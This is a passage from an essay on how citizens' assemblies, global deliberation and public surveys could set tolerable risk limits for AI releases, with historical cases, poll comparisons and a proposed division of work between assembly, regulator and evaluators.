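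An early version of these assemblies met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for splicing genes. The mayor feared a plague, and scientists argued in public on both sides. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes how the city set up a board of residents that included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board allowed the research with safeguards similar to those scientists had recommended a year earlier. Observer credits these clear rules with making Cambridge a centre of biotechnology. The rules may have helped, but the city also had Harvard and MIT. The case is better evidence that people without special training could follow a technical dispute and reach a workable decision. However, the residents were deciding about a danger to their own city, whereas an AI model can harm people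 anywhere.

In 2024 Taiwan consulted a larger group about a diffuse harm, scammers' use of deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) in online advertisements. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, says the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do. It then chose 447 people to match the population and sat them at virtual tables of ten, where each had to persuade the others before an idea could go further. Tang told the AI Now Institute that Taiwan concentrates on fraud people are experiencing now and does not talk about the risk of extinction. Legal drafts followed the discussions, and within months the legislature had passed a law requiring large platforms to verify advertisers. This shows that deliberation can be quick when a government wants the answer, though these participants were choosing a remedy and did not have to decide how much fraud was tolerable.

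Other assemblies take longer. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes an American council of 100 people who would serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions (the written principles that companies use to train their models) from a pool that others had drafted, and the government would enforce their choice through its contracts. Members would need a three-month briefing before they started, by which time a company might have replaced its best model. But a judgement about tolerable risk can outlast many generations of a technology, so an assembly that sets a limit on risk does not have to meet again for every model. British nuclear regulators still use figures for tolerable risk that they proposed in 1988.

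Small assemblies also leave some people out. In a random group of 150, the margin of error on a vote is about eight percentage points, and a minority making up 2% of the population has a 5% chance of having no member. Organisers can reserve seats for the groups most exposed to a harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks AI tools could also let many more people take part than the tens or hundreds who do now.

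Even a representative assembly can be for show. In November about 150 randomly chosen citizens from all 27 EU countries finished a three-month panel on democracy that covered AI among other topics. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that they made 23 recommendations, which the European Commission says will inform its work. That promise is almost impossible to break. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* argues that such exercises are not all for show, because many of the people involved believe in them deeply, but their sincerity does not oblige a company or government to act on the results.

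*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) sets out milestones for judging how democratic a process is. A simpler test is whether the sponsor promised, before the assembly met, to adopt the assembly's answer by a certain date or publish reasons for refusing. People may care about such a promise as much as about any one danger. When the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP, 2023) asked Americans to help rank AI risks, it found them more concerned about good governance than about specific risks.

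### An assembly for the world

An American legislature answers to American voters, but its decisions affect people everywhere. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* points out that a few companies in two countries control the leading models and collect the revenue, while job losses will be global. If organisers drew 1,000 people at random from the world's population, about 40 would be American and 170 Chinese. Nearly 800 would come from countries with little say over the most capable models.

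In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Their argument is partly about fairness but mostly about trust between rivals. They compare the AI race to the stag hunt from game theory. The hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, and each would rather have a share of the stag than a hare. But a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after a hare instead.

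The earlier example of two AI companies fits this description. The yearly chance of a catastrophe was 1% if both waited for better safeguards, 4% if only one waited and 3% if neither did. Let q be the chance, in company A's opinion, that company B will wait. If A waits, it expects a risk of 4 − 3q per cent. If it continues, it expects 3 + q. Waiting is safer when

4 − 3q < 3 + q, which gives q > 1/4.

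If A also thinks that having the market to itself is worth two percentage points of risk, q has to be above 1/2. Anything that makes B's promise more believable can therefore change what A does, without anyone forcing A.

Landemore and Tang think companies need a way to verify what each is doing and a witness they all trust before they can believe one another. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do the verifying. But evaluators that a company brings in to judge it against thresholds it wrote itself would not reassure a rival, let alone the rival's government. An assembly could supply a standard that neither side wrote.

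This is a good argument against thresholds that companies set for themselves, but it is less clear that everyone would trust an assembly as a witness. Organisers could not choose members by lottery in China without the Chinese government's permission, and the US government might then doubt that the Chinese members were free to speak.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes writing a constitution for AI with the public in three stages. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and never do, and produce a draft within months. People from many countries would then discuss and correct the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify or replace the text.

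Some of this has been done before. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries within a week, and in 2022 Meta held online discussions about harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. Landemore advised a 2023 OpenAI programme that funded ten teams to test ways of consulting the public, and complains that it fell far short of what the company's reach could support.

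The first stage has a serious gap, because it reaches only people who use chatbots, and many non-beneficiaries would never see the question. Landemore admits that the sample might be unrepresentative and that the models summarising the answers are themselves biased, often towards more secular or individualist values than those of any society. The later stages are meant to correct these problems, but they would take years.

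The finished constitution would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments that ignored it would damage their reputations and perhaps lose access to joint research or computer chips. This can work for a principle such as "never help anyone build a biological weapon", but a risk limit of one in 1,000 a year can work only if somebody has the power to measure the risk and stop a release. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make global citizen deliberation central to international AI governance, would face the same problem. For now, national regulators would have to turn a global assembly's answer into law.

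### What surveys measure

Surveys are cheaper than assemblies and can reach people who would never give up three months to attend one. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) asked people to weigh the benefits of particular uses of legal AI against their risks. In June 2025 they surveyed 488 Germans, selected to match the population by age, gender and education. Participants were given a story in which a tenant and a landlord both ask an AI for legal advice. When the two fail to agree, another AI settles the dispute without a human judge.

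Respondents then rated how far they agreed that the benefits outweigh the risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.29 for legal advice and 3.28 for settling the dispute. The EU's AI Act classes settling the dispute as high-risk, but not giving legal advice. The respondents' averages don't reflect that distinction, though one story about a rented flat is a narrow test.

Their reasons are more useful than their scores. They named 17 kinds of risk from AI legal advice and eight kinds of benefit. The most common worry was that the AI would make mistakes. For settling disputes, the second most common was the lack of a human element, which measuring the error rate would not detect. Some respondents said their answer depended on whether lawyers supervised the system, which is a question of deployment scope.

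A score of 3.29 cannot serve as a limit, because two people who both answer 4 might tolerate different rates of bad advice, say one case in 100 and one in 10,000.

Another problem with polls about the pace of AI is that their results vary a great deal. Hendrix (2026) compares five polls from this year in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Too fast, slow down or stop |
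|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January, 1,005 voters | The pace at which the use of AI is moving | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | What companies should do about the speed of AI research | 55% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Whether companies should stop or slow down until someone can evaluate safety | 77% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | The pace at which AI is developing | 64% |
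| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October, 1,381 voters | The pace at which AI is advancing | 71% |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls took place about a week apart, but only 12% of respondents wanted companies to stop in the CBS poll, compared with 30% in the Quinnipiac poll. Quinnipiac's options to stop or slow down included the words "until their safety can be evaluated", which probably made them easier to accept. The polls also had different samples and methods, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

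A proper test of whether wording affects people's answers gives differently worded questions to similar groups at the same time. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. In one group, 72% preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 to one with a one in three chance of saving everybody. Another group faced the same choice described in terms of deaths, and only 22% preferred the programme under which 400 would certainly die. A regulator who asks how many deaths people will accept may get a different limit from one who asks how many lives they want to protect.

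Answers also depend on what else people have in mind. A September poll for Politico questioned more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report of the results, says that between 45% and 51% in each country favoured a pause in building more powerful AI. Among Trump voters, 44% wanted a pause and 40% did not. But when the pollsters mentioned competition with other countries, nearly half of these voters said the United States must not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

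Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, concludes that polls give only broad indications of how the public would judge different proposals. None of these polls asked what probability of harm people would accept. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a talk at Harvard, the typical audience member put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 50%. AI researchers gave a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. The Harvard audience chose to attend, so it may be unusually worried. These estimates also don't show how much risk people would accept, because someone who expects a 50% chance of disaster may be willing to accept almost none.

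Even if a survey asked the right question, officials would have to decide how to combine the answers. Suppose it asked 1,000 people for the highest yearly chance of a major attack that they would accept from a new model.

| Highest acceptable chance per year | People |
|---|---|
| Zero | 300 |
| 1 in 1 million | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 250 |
| 1 in 100 | 150 |

The median is one in a million. The mean is about one in 570, or 1,750 times as high, because the 150 most tolerant people pull it up. If everyone had a veto, the limit would be zero. Answers to the 2023 survey of AI researchers were less skewed, with a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Choosing the median is another value judgement, though it seems fair because it gives each person equal influence however extreme their answer.

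### Can the public judge small risks?

Some critics would not ask the public for such numbers. Stephen Breyer argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), published the year before he joined the Supreme Court, that public alarm pushes Congress and agencies to spend heavily on tiny risks while larger ones get less attention. He cited a waste site in New Hampshire that was already clean enough for a child to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year. Another $9.3 million of cleanup would have raised that to 245 days, although the site was a swamp and no children were eating the soil. Breyer wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, partly insulated from politics, to set priorities across agencies.

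The legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggested a psychological cause in *Probability Neglect* (2002). When an outcome arouses strong feelings, people concentrate on how bad it is and pay little attention to how likely it is. He cited an experiment in which the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, the typical participant would pay $1, and to avoid a 99% chance, $18. If members of an assembly think about an AI catastrophe as these people thought about the shock, they may respond in much the same way to a risk of one in 100 and a risk of one in a million.

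The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that lay people often mean more by "risk" than the number of deaths. When members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, they put nuclear power first, while experts put it 20th. The members ranked it first even though they thought it killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list. They were responding to dread of a disaster, a lack of control and an unfair division of risks and benefits. Those are legitimate concerns, especially when people have not chosen the risk.

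Sunstein's evidence is a reason not to ask the public how likely a harm is, and Slovic's is a reason not to let experts alone decide how much it matters. But the two questions can't be separated completely, because dread may distort how much risk a person will accept as well as their estimate of the risk. Organisers can reduce this distortion by showing risks side by side and expressing them as numbers of deaths. In a country of 340 million, an individual risk of death of one in a million a year means 340 deaths a year, and one in 10,000 means 34,000. A member who gave the same answer for both risks could then reconsider. Researchers could test how well this works by asking members the same questions before and after the hearings.

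### Dividing the work on one release

Suppose a company again wants to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software, but this time a national agency can block the release. The agency has promised to adopt the limits an assembly sets or explain publicly why it will not.

Experts first describe the choice by listing the harms, who would bear them and who would benefit, with a range of likelihoods for each deployment scope. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows what such a briefing could contain. Its 272 experts estimated that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next five years, or about 2% a year. They judged that practical safeguards would help, but that the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks would stay above 10%. These figures are opinions, so a briefing should show how widely the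 experts disagreed.

Members of the assembly, who include non-users, can send the list back if it leaves out a harm they care about. They then answer the value questions, and the rest of the work goes back to people with technical or legal authority. The figures in the table are invented.

| Who | What they hand on |
|---|---|
| Experts to the assembly | Harms, benefits and likelihoods for three scopes, with the disagreements shown |
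| Assembly to the agency | At most a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack, 95% confidence, and a fund for victims who do not use the model |
| Agency to the evaluators | A published rule in those terms, with a baseline and a list of required tests |
| Evaluators to the agency | Upper bounds of 1 in 300 for open access, 1 in 700 with identity checks and 1 in 2,500 for vetted security firms |
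| Agency to the company | Permission to release the model to vetted firms only |

The assembly does not vote on the model, and the evaluators do not choose the confidence level. If a test requires a value choice that nobody foresaw, the evaluators report the result under both options, and the agency chooses between them in public.

Emergencies need a separate rule. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* describes the conflict between responding quickly and keeping public power within limits that people have justified in advance. The agency could have standing permission to narrow a model's scope within hours, but have to go back to the assembly before widening it.

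If new tests showed the model to be more dangerous, the agency would change its decision but keep the same limit. The limit should be reviewed on a fixed schedule, perhaps every two years, and sooner if the reasons behind it change. That could happen if the model began to harm a group the members had never considered, or if hospitals needed it to defend themselves against attackers who already had something equally capable. A company's complaint that its model had failed the test would not justify an early review. To notice such changes, the agency would need data on who uses the model and who is harmed by it. Ziosi and colleagues describe this kind of monitoring as largely voluntary and fragmented, so the agency would have to make providing the data a condition of release.
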